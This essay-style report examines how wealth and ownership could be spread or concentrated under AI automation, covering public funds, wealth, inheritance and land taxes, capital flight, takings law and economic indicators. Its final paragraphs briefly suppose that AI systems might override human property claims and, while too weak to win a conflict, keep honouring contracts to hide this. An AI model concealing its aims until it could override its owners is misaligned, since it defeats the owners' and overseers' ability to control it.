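Political pressure on Norway's fund is mostly about what it owns. In November 2025 parliament suspended the fund's rules on selling shares for ethical reasons while it reviewed them, after the finance minister warned that the rules might force the fund to sell its shares in the largest American technology companies. The fund has little power over the companies it keeps, because it owns about 1.5 per cent of each on average. That month it voted against a pay package for Elon Musk worth up to $1 trillion, but Tesla's other shareholders easily approved the package.

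A fund like Norway's could help countries without leading AI developers, because it can buy shares in other countries' companies. It also protects well against dilution, as long as the new wealth is in companies whose shares it can buy. Norway's government refused in 2018 and again in 2024 to let the fund invest in unlisted companies, while Alaska's fund does invest in them. However, the safety of a foreign fund's shares depends on the host country, and the governments that nationalised oil took mostly foreign property.

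### A public stake in AI companies

Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a $7 trillion fund that would hold a 50 per cent stake in the major American AI companies (Cameron, 2026, *Silicon Valley Socialism*). A public commission would use the fund's votes to block harmful decisions, and the fund would pay out 5 per cent of its value each year, or about $1,300 per adult.

Cameron objects that the government cannot use the fund to pay families and also keep its control of the companies. Technology companies pay small dividends because they reinvest their profits, so the fund would have to sell shares to pay families, and would lose votes with every sale. Cameron is right about the conflict, but it would take a long time to matter. If the companies paid no dividends and their value grew by 20 per cent a year, a fund that sold 5 per cent of its remaining shares each year would still own 30 per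 cent of the companies after a decade. That stake would be worth nearly four times as much as the original half.

Cameron's other objections are harder to answer. Sanders wants the public to be able to slow AI down, which would reduce the profits the fund depends on. Taking half of the companies' shares would also lower the price of the rest. And a government that earned money from AI companies would have a reason to protect them. Zuckerman, in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI may be looking for insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their struggle to make a profit. A fund that owned a little of every large company would have less reason to favour any of them, but also less control over them.

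### Accounts that people cannot sell

Universal basic capital puts shares in each person's name. This guards against later cuts in payments, because a legislature would have to take back property that people already hold. Alaska could reduce its dividend with one veto, but taking shares from every citizen's account would be a seizure under most constitutions.

People must not be able to sell the shares, or ownership could quickly become concentrated again. From 1992 Russia gave every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people sold theirs cheaply for cash or put them into investment funds that collapsed, and company insiders ended up with much of the industry. Growiec and colleagues therefore recommend accounts that nobody can transfer or add to. But an owner with a medical emergency could not then sell her shares to pay for treatment.

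The cost of giving everyone a stake depends on timing. In the earlier example, $100,000 in an index fund before a tenfold boom was enough to produce $40,000 a year afterwards. Giving every American adult that much would take $27 trillion of shares, about 40 per cent of everything households hold in the stock market. If share prices rose with the economy, the same shares would cost ten times as much after the boom. A government could spread the cost by requiring large companies to give a small part of their shares each year to a public fund that issued equal stakes to everyone.

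The United States has already tried spreading ownership on a very small scale. A 2025 law puts $1,000 into an investment account for each child born from 2025 to 2028 and generally bars withdrawals until the child turns 18. If the account grew tenfold to $10,000 in a boom and then paid 4 per cent a year, the child would receive $400 a year.

### Taxing fortunes, spending and inheritance

A progressive capital tax takes a larger percentage of a larger fortune each year, so it directly counters the tendency of rich families to pull ahead by saving more. In the earlier example of two families earning 20 per cent, one fortune grew by 18 per cent a year and the other by 14. A yearly tax of 3.4 per cent on the faster-growing fortune would make both grow at the same rate.

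How heavily a wealth tax falls on owners depends on their returns. A 2 per cent tax takes 40 per cent of an owner's capital income when capital returns 5 per cent, but only 10 per cent when it returns 20 per cent. A rate that parliament chose before a boom could therefore have little effect during the boom and become severe when returns fell again.

Trammell and Patel expect a capital tax to slow growth more under full automation than it does now, because saving itself would drive growth. They still recommend it, because they see no other way to keep ownership of machines widely spread. Without that aim, they see little reason to keep private property. The state could own everything and share the proceeds, while AI entrepreneurs competed to run its businesses. That arrangement would make everyone's livelihood depend on officials, the danger that spreading ownership is supposed to avoid.

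A flat consumption tax, with the revenue returned to everyone in equal amounts, would do much less to discourage saving. But it would let ownership concentrate, since a tycoon who lives modestly and reinvests the rest would pay almost nothing. Wealthy people could also put off spending until a government lowered the rate. Growiec and colleagues expect income to move from AI software to the computers and robots that run it, so a tax on using the software would probably raise less and less over time.

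An inheritance tax would probably discourage saving less than a yearly tax on capital. Trammell and Patel cite research finding that about half of what people leave to heirs is money they had expected to spend themselves before they died. They suggest taxing large inheritances and subsidising small ones, perhaps with a payment to every newborn. This would help children whose parents own nothing and can no longer earn a wage.

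An inheritance tax would have to be very high to stop concentration by itself. A 40 per cent tax once every forty years takes about as much as a wealth tax of 1.3 per cent a year. The family whose fortune grows by 18 per cent quadruples its wealth relative to the other in that time, so the inheritance tax would have to be 75 per cent to bring them level. Founders would also keep their whole fortunes while they lived, and trusts that outlast their creators would escape the tax unless the law covered them.

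Trammell and Patel also suggest a minimum spending rule, like the one for American charitable foundations, to keep heavy savers' wealth from outgrowing everyone else's. Other measures, such as letting banks invest deposits more freely and making it easier for fast-growing companies to go public, would help small investors earn higher returns.

### When new investment goes elsewhere

A country that taxes capital heavily may lose it. Owners cannot ship a factory abroad, but they can build the next one there. Suppose an investor has one unit of capital in each of two countries, and one of them raises its tax. She leaves the existing factory where it is and puts all her returns into the low-tax country. That country will hold twice as much of her capital as the other when her total has grown from two units to three, which at a yearly return of $r$ takes

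$$t=\frac{\ln 1.5}{\ln(1+r)}$$

years. If she spends what she earns in the high-tax country and reinvests only the rest, it takes longer.

| Yearly return | If she reinvests everything | If she reinvests only what she earns in the low-tax country |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.3 years | 14.2 years |
| 20% | 2.2 years | 3.8 years |
| 100% | 7 months | 1 year |

Trammell and Patel give round figures of a decade at 5 per cent and one year at 100 per cent. The government has time to notice the loss and change the tax in the slow case, but in the fast case much of the new capital could go abroad before the legislature next debates a budget.

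Equipment that wears out quickly makes the problem worse, because she can move the money for replacing it to the low-tax country too. Suppose she has $100 million of AI chips in each country, they lose 30 per cent of their value a year, and she earns 5 per cent after covering that loss. If she spends both the replacement money and the profit in the low-tax country, she will have $140 million of chips there and $70 million in the other country. Even at this low return, the two-to-one gap opens in a single year.

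Full automation would also let owners locate production in more places. Factories today need skilled workers, who live in particular countries, but a robot factory could operate almost anywhere with power and materials. Trammell and Patel consider machines in international waters or in space, outside every government's reach.

A government can avoid part of the problem by taxing its citizens' assets wherever they are held. The United States taxes its citizens even when they live abroad. In 2010 it threatened a 30 per cent tax on American payments to foreign banks that failed to report their American customers. Trammell and Patel credit this threat with ending Swiss banking secrecy. But owners can still emigrate, as dozens of rich Norwegians did after Norway raised its wealth tax in 2022, and foreign shareholders would escape such a tax.

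Public ownership handles company relocation better than taxation does, because a shareholder receives dividends wherever the company moves. A government could also charge companies based on their sales in the country. A company could avoid that charge only by giving up its customers there. Growiec and colleagues survey one proposal that would use such a charge to fund universal basic capital.

Governments could agree on a common tax, but each would gain by breaking the agreement. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed that large multinational companies should pay at least 15 per cent tax. In January 2026 they exempted American-based companies from the main rules, after the United States threatened to retaliate. Today's tax havens are mostly small and vulnerable to sanctions. Trammell and Patel warn that under full automation, a haven that attracted enough capital could outgrow the countries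 trying to punish it. Trammell and Patel also hope AI will make such agreements easier to monitor and enforce. If AIs come to own capital themselves, the agreement would have to cover them too.

### Land stays where it is

A land tax avoids capital flight because owners can't move land abroad, and it does not reduce the amount of land. It also returns some of the gain to the public when data centres and solar farms raise land prices. The government has to value the land separately from what people have built on it, which is difficult when a field and its irrigation system sell together.

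The tax cannot exceed what the land earns. If an acre rents for $1,000 a year and the tax is $1,100, nobody will want to own it. Natural resources earn about 5 per cent of income, so such a tax could raise roughly that much at most. Cities can raise more now because people pay to live near one another, but Trammell and Patel expect this advantage to disappear if capital can move freely.

If land's share of American income were also 5 per cent, taxing all of it away would raise $1.5 trillion today, far less than the federal government spends. That is $5,700 per adult. After a tenfold boom it would be $57,000, enough to live on if rents stay reasonable, but inequality would remain extreme because owners of machines and companies would keep nearly all the other income. A land tax can therefore support a minimum income without doing much to spread ownership. It would become far more powerful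 if machines eventually filled the available space and land took most of the income.

Taxing away all land rent would make bare land almost worthless to its current owners, including homeowners who have no other wealth. Phasing the tax in over decades, or exempting modest homes, would reduce that loss but raise less revenue.

### When a tax becomes a taking

Some people consider heavy taxation itself a violation of property rights. The philosopher Robert Nozick wrote in 1974 that taxing earnings from labour is "on a par with forced labor". This comparison is much weaker when machines do the work, but he also thought that people are entitled to whatever they acquired justly, including capital. Liam Murphy and Thomas Nagel replied in *The Myth of Ownership* (2002) that people have no right to their pre-tax income, because the laws that make that income possible include the tax system.

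Courts generally let governments set high taxes, within limits. In 2013 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Hungary had violated a civil servant's property rights by taxing part of her severance pay at 98 per cent. She lost about half of the whole payment to tax, under a law that had taken effect shortly before she lost her job. A tax on capital is easier to defend if it applies to everyone in the same position, the legislature announces it in advance, and owners can challenge it in court.

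Predictability also affects how much people invest. Suppose an investor needs to earn $r$ a year after tax. With a tax rate of $t$ on profits, she builds only if the project earns $r/(1-t)$. With no tax but a yearly chance $p$ that the government will seize everything, she needs about $r+p$. The risk of seizure therefore deters her as much as a tax of

$$t=\frac{p}{r+p}$$

If an investor needs a 5 per cent yearly return, a 1 per cent yearly risk of seizure deters as much investment as a 17 per cent tax on returns, and a 10 per cent risk deters as much as a 67 per cent tax. The tax raises money every year, but the risk of seizure raises none unless the seizure happens.

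The design of a tax can reduce the damage further. Norway taxes oil profits at 78 per cent but lets companies deduct most of their investment costs straight away. If a company could deduct all of them at that rate, a $100 million project would cost it $22 million after tax, and it would keep 22 per cent of the profit. Its percentage return would be the same as without the tax, because the state would in effect be a partner paying its share of the costs.

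In theory, a one-time levy on capital does not harm investment, because the capital already exists, but this holds only if owners neither see the levy coming nor expect another. In a 1990 history of such levies, the economist Barry Eichengreen found that most had failed because long political debate gave owners time to move their wealth. The main exception was Japan under American occupation after the Second World War. Sanders's proposal to take half of the AI companies has the same weakness, since investors can read the bill before Congress votes and would wonder afterwards whether the government would take the other half.

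A legislature could instead pass a law now that would raise the tax on capital in steps as workers' share of national income fell. Investors would know the schedule before they invested, and the tax would not rise if workers' share held steady. Voters would also have decided the policy while they could still press their demands by striking. A later legislature could repeal the schedule, so the early revenue would be most secure if the government used it to buy shares for citizens' own accounts.

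## Reading today's signs of continuity or rupture

A tax that rises as workers' share of income falls needs an official figure to trigger it, and the American government publishes more than one. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports that workers received 52.7 per cent of what nonfarm businesses produced in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. Pay and benefits made up 49.6 per cent of all domestic income in the same quarter, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). With a threshold of 50 per cent, the tax would already be rising under the second measure but not the first.

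The table lists workers' share and five other readings that a forecaster could follow.

| Measure | Latest reading | Absorbed, ownership spreads | Absorbed, ownership concentrates | Rupture | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers' share of income | 52.7% or 49.6% | Steady, or falling while other income replaces wages | Falling, with little to replace wages | Perhaps no change beforehand | Definitions differ, and it leaves out who owns capital |
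| Businesses using AI | 25% | Rising | Rising | Rising until the break | A corner shop counts as much as a giant |
| AI investment and GDP | Spending of 2.5% of GDP a year has raised GDP by 0.3% | Growth, with widely shared profits | Growth, with profits going to a few | Investors may hold back | Imports and missing profits distort GDP |
| Capital's share of the price of electronics, along the whole supply chain | About 50%, flat | Could rise | Could rise towards 100% | Rulers or AIs need workers less | High profit margins raise it too |
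| Long-term interest rates after inflation | Somewhat high | Higher | Higher still if people race to save | Higher or lower | Good and bad futures can have the same effect |
| Government moves on AI and chip companies | Negotiated stakes and one temporary takeover | Taxes or purchases under a statute | Deals that favour large owners | Seizure without law or payment | Owners may agree under threat |

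### Workers' share of income

The two American figures differ in what they cover and whose earnings they count. The Bureau of Labor Statistics figure covers businesses and includes an estimate of what self-employed people earn from their work. The Commerce Department figure covers the whole economy, including government and housing, but counts only employees' pay.

Workers' share of income has been falling since about 2000, long before businesses had chatbots, so AI cannot explain most of the decline. Some economists doubt that the share has fallen at all. In the interview with Patel, Imas mentioned research that found no fall once the accounting rules were held constant. For example, statisticians now count software and research as investment, which raises measured capital income but not employees' pay, and so lowers workers' share.

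Workers' share can also fall while their pay rises. Over the year to the third quarter, hourly pay rose by 0.7 per cent after inflation, while output per hour rose by 2.4 per cent. If every citizen held an equal stake in a public fund, workers' share could fall to 20 per cent while most people grew richer, but the share would be the same if one family owned the fund.

### How many businesses use AI

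A quarter of American business establishments use AI, according to Census Bureau figures reported in Lichtenberg's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). The Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) shows that the share was between 17 and 20 per cent from December 2025 to May 2026. Older figures are not comparable, because in November 2025 the Bureau began asking about AI use "in any business function".

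Other surveys give very different rates. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18 per cent of firms used AI around the end of 2025, or 32 per cent when firms are weighted by number of employees. Suppose a town has one company with 1,000 workers and 99 shops with 10 each. If only the company uses AI, 1 per cent of firms have adopted it, but about half of all workers are employed by a firm that uses it. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) cites a survey in which about 41 per cent of individuals reported using generative AI for work.

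None of these rates measures how much work AI does. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, and that its effects on jobs so far look small and mixed. Lichtenberg reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies had blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026. This count leaves out companies that stopped hiring without laying anyone off.

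AI adoption matters for property mainly because it shows how much time legislatures have to respond. It does not show whether they are using that time, or whether a company's directors could still run the business without its AI.

### Investment and growth

Estimates of AI spending vary with the baseline. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, puts American spending on data centres and their equipment at roughly $840 billion a year, or about 2.5 per cent of GDP, of which only 1.3 percentage points are above the 2015 to 2022 trend. Goldman Sachs estimates that AI hardware investment has risen by 2.1 per cent of GDP from its 2022 level.

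Furman, an economist who advised President Obama, used a Federal Reserve model to estimate how much this spending had changed the economy. The extra spending was worth 1.3 per cent of GDP, but about 1 percentage point of that went on imported equipment, which doesn't count towards GDP. The buildout alone had therefore raised GDP by only about 0.3 per cent by the third quarter of 2026. The stock market boom, which encouraged shareholders to spend more, brought the total to about 0.6 per cent. Furman left out any productivity gains from AI, which he considers small and debatable so far.

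GDP may also miss some of AI's income. *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (Juniewicz, Carey and colleagues, 2026) estimates that American growth has been about 0.3 percentage points higher than reported, because the statistics miss most of the income that Nvidia generates in the United States. They think the gap could reach 2 points by 2028. Someone relying on official GDP to detect a takeoff could therefore notice it late.

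Productivity figures are no easier to interpret. Output per hour grew at an annual rate of 4.9 per cent in the third quarter, the fastest since 2020. But a measure that also accounts for capital and how hard firms work their staff and equipment grew by 0.07 per cent in the year to the first quarter, according to CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*. Carollo and colleagues think most of the recent improvement began before generative AI spread.

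The way companies pay for data centres may matter more for ownership than how much they spend. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, projects investment averaging 3.6 per cent of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032. The five largest spenders are on course to invest more than their operating cash flow in 2026 for the first time, so they increasingly rent data centres from developers that borrow from banks and private lenders. A pension fund that lends $1 million to a data centre at 7 per cent receives $70,000 a year even if the centre's profits grow tenfold, but it could lose much of the $1 million if the only tenant leaves.

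Seven companies account for about two fifths of the rise in the value of American listed companies since ChatGPT's release in 2022, according to Furman. The gains did not necessarily go to only a few people, because even a retired nurse's fund probably holds shares in all seven.

### Are machines making more machines?

Trammell proposes a more direct sign of full automation, the network-adjusted capital share. In an interview with Epoch AI, he explained it with a $5 cup of coffee. Suppose $1 goes to the cafe's workers, $1 to its owners and $3 to suppliers of beans, cups and electricity. Those suppliers in turn pay their own workers, owners and suppliers. Leaving taxes aside, every dollar eventually goes to either labour or capital.

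For a product $i$, capital's share is

$$c_i=k_i+\sum_j a_{ij}c_j$$

where $k_i$ is the part of its price that goes directly to its maker's owners, and $a_{ij}$ is the part that its maker spends on product $j$. Suppose a robot factory pays 10 per cent of its revenue to workers, 40 per cent to owners and 50 per cent for chips. The chip factory pays 20 per cent to workers, 50 per cent to owners and 30 per cent for robots. Solving the two equations gives capital 76 per cent of the price of a robot. Workers therefore receive 24 per cent, although the robot factory's own payroll is only 10 per cent.

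Trammell points out that if the share for security robots reached 100 per cent, a dictator could produce them without any workers and might be harder to overthrow.

The data show no sign of this yet. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, last updated in July 2026, reports that capital's share in American electronics is flat or slightly falling, and that the highest share in any industry is below its peak from earlier this century. For semiconductors alone, Trammell found a split of about 50–50 between capital and labor, but the detailed tables come out only every five years.

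The measure could rise for reasons other than automation. If a chip company with no close rivals doubled its prices, more of each dollar would go to its owners, even though it hadn't replaced any workers. The measure could also rise too late to be a warning. Trammell thinks it would rise early enough if factories automated first, but not if AI software improved explosively before much changed in the physical economy. It might also rise too late if factories in Japan automated before American ones.

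The Stanford project, which Trammell works on, grades twelve indicators by how strongly they point to explosive growth. Six are neutral, four give mild evidence and two give strong evidence. The two strong ones are capital's share of income and the share of business capital that consists of software and research. Both have continued to rise along their old trends. The method compares each indicator with its 2010 level, so a trend that began before modern AI can count as strong evidence. The project has found no decisive evidence of a transformation.

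### Inferring expectations from interest rates

Long-term interest rates partly depend on what savers expect, whereas the indicators so far describe the present economy. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in 2023 that if people expected transformative AI soon, real interest rates (rates after inflation) would be high. People who expected AI to make them much richer or kill them would have little reason to save, so borrowers would have to offer higher rates to persuade anyone to lend.

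Suppose that someone would normally lend for ten years at zero interest, and that an extra dollar would be worth a tenth as much to her if she became ten times richer. The table gives the yearly interest rate she would need under different beliefs.

| What she believes about the next ten years | Rate she needs |
|---|---|
| A 10% chance of becoming ten times richer | 0.9% |
| A 50% chance of becoming ten times richer | 6.2% |
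| A 50% chance that AI kills everyone | 7.2% |
| A 50% chance that nobody honours the bond | 7.2% |

A high interest rate could therefore mean that savers expect prosperity, extinction or the loss of their property. But fear of seizure could instead lower the rate on government bonds, if savers thought the state would take company shares but still repay its debts. A small chance of great wealth hardly affects the rate, so the rate could be low even if lenders think rapid growth is possible.

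In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), the same researchers supported the argument with data from many countries, which showed that higher expected growth went with higher real interest rates. When they first wrote, American 30-year inflation-protected bonds yielded about 1.5 per cent. They concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away or markets were badly wrong. The yield was about 2.5 per cent in 2025, but government borrowing and central bank policy also affect it. Stanford described the 10-year rate in July 2026 as high but not clearly outside its historical range.

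One objection, in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), is that economic growth can take different forms. AI might provide more of what people already buy, but it might also create new things they would want to save for. People who thought they could buy an extra fifty healthy years in 2045 might save more today, which would push interest rates down.

Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, adds another reason to save. In his model, AI takes over all human work on the day it arrives, and each household gets a share of the income from that work according to its wealth:

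$$\text{household's share relative to the average}=\left(\frac{\text{its wealth}}{\text{average wealth}}\right)^{\lambda}$$

The formula takes this simple form when all other households have average wealth. If $\lambda$ is 0, every household gets the same share. If $\lambda$ is 1, a household that is 10 per cent richer than average gets 10 per cent more AI income, and if $\lambda$ is 4, it gets 46 per cent more. Everyone therefore saves to get ahead, but because everyone does, nobody gains a larger share.

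This race raises both saving and interest rates, even though more saving usually lowers rates. This happens because only capital, such as company shares, counts towards a household's share of AI income, so bonds have to pay much more to attract buyers. Maresca took the yearly probabilities of transformative AI arriving from the researcher Ajeya Cotra and the forecasting site Metaculus, and assumed that productivity would grow by 30 per cent a year after it arrived.

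| | One-year real rate | 30-year real rate |
|---|---|---|
| Model, equal shares of AI income ($\lambda=0$) | 3.1% | 5.7–7.2% |
| Model, shares in proportion to wealth ($\lambda=1$) | 9.9–16.3% | 12.2–12.5% |
| Model, large advantage for the rich ($\lambda=4$) | 10.9–18.5% | 13.3–15.4% |
| Actual American rates in 2025 | About 1% | About 2.5% |

Actual rates are far below the model's, probably because most savers do not share the forecasts of transformative AI or do not act on them. If savers expected transformative AI but doubted that their present wealth would give them a claim on its income ($\lambda=0$), the 30-year rate would still be more than twice as high as it is.

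The model also exaggerates how strongly people would react. It starts with households saving about 80 per cent of output, which Maresca calls extreme, and assumes that they are all equally rich and share the beliefs of AI specialists. Low interest rates are therefore some evidence that a savings race has not begun, but weak evidence about whether property will be secure if one does.

### What governments have done about ownership

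In August 2025 the American government agreed to buy about 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion. It paid $20.47 a share when the market price was $24.80, a discount worth about $1.9 billion. Existing shareholders gave up about a tenth of the company for money that Intel was already due to receive from grants and a defence award, though the money now came with fewer conditions. Intel's board consented, and the government agreed to vote with the board on most matters. The legal basis is less certain, because the 2022 law behind the grants does not expressly authorise buying shares, and Congress did not vote on the deal. In December 2025 the government agreed to put up to $150 million into xLight, a start-up developing lasers for chipmaking, also in exchange for shares.

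Nvidia and its rival AMD gave the American government no shares, but in August 2025 they agreed to pay it 15 per cent of their revenue from certain chip sales to China, and received only export licences in return. The deal was legally doubtful, because the constitution forbids taxes on exports and a 2018 statute forbids charging for such licences. In January 2026 the government instead put a 25 per cent tariff on some advanced chips entering the country, including chips on their way to China, under a trade law that lets the president restrict imports.

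The Netherlands temporarily went further. In September 2025 its government used a 1952 emergency law to gain power over major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in Nijmegen. A Dutch court separately suspended the chief executive and put nearly all the shares under an independent manager. The Chinese parent company remained the owner but lost control. After China blocked exports of Nexperia's chips and carmakers warned of shortages, the government suspended its order in November, although the court's measures stayed in place. Both steps had a basis in Dutch law, and neither included compensation for the owner's loss of control.

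The American government has also threatened to requisition AI. In February 2026 the Defense Department warned that it might invoke the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, which would not let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The department labelled the company a supply-chain risk instead. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California granted it a preliminary injunction. The government had not taken any of Anthropic's property.

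By the summer, politicians were discussing stakes in the AI developers themselves. In June, President Trump said the government might take shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Tech Times, *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI*, 2026). He told reporters that this would make the public partners in the AI revolution (Lichtenberg, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, 2026). Sam Altman then reportedly suggested that leading AI companies each give 5 per cent of their shares to American public funds (Moon, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, 2026). As of early July, Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a stake (PYMNTS, *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm*, 2026).

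A 5 per cent stake in a company worth $1 trillion would be worth about $185 for each American adult. A company's board could lawfully donate new shares if it followed the company's own rules, but this would dilute existing shareholders without compensating them. Sanders's proposal to take half of the major AI companies would have a clearer procedure because it would go through Congress, but courts would probably have to decide whether owners were due compensation.

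No government took an owner's shares outright in these cases. The American deals still give some reason for concern, because officials negotiated them privately with companies that needed licences, grants or goodwill from the government. Small shareholders have no part in such negotiations, and the courts may never review a deal if both parties are content with it.

### Outcomes that still look alike

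The statistics in the table cannot yet distinguish among the first three outcomes, in which property claims hold and spread, hold and concentrate, or hold only on paper. Workers' falling share of income and the gains of a few companies slightly favour concentration over spreading, but neither figure measures how many people own the companies. None of the statistics measures whether owners could still overrule or replace the AI systems that run their businesses.

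Suppose a reader thinks concentration and the loss of control are equally likely, and that either would make workers' share of income 80 per cent likely to fall. If the share does fall, she should still think them equally likely. If the share would be only 50 per cent likely to fall when ownership spreads, then a fall favours concentration over spreading by 1.6 to 1, too little to change most people's minds.

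The readings also cannot rule out that a government will seize property later, or that AI systems will override human claims. Governments have reasons to hide a planned seizure, and AI systems not yet strong enough to win a conflict would have reasons to keep honouring contracts. Before either happened, adoption, investment and profits could all rise as they would if property were secure.
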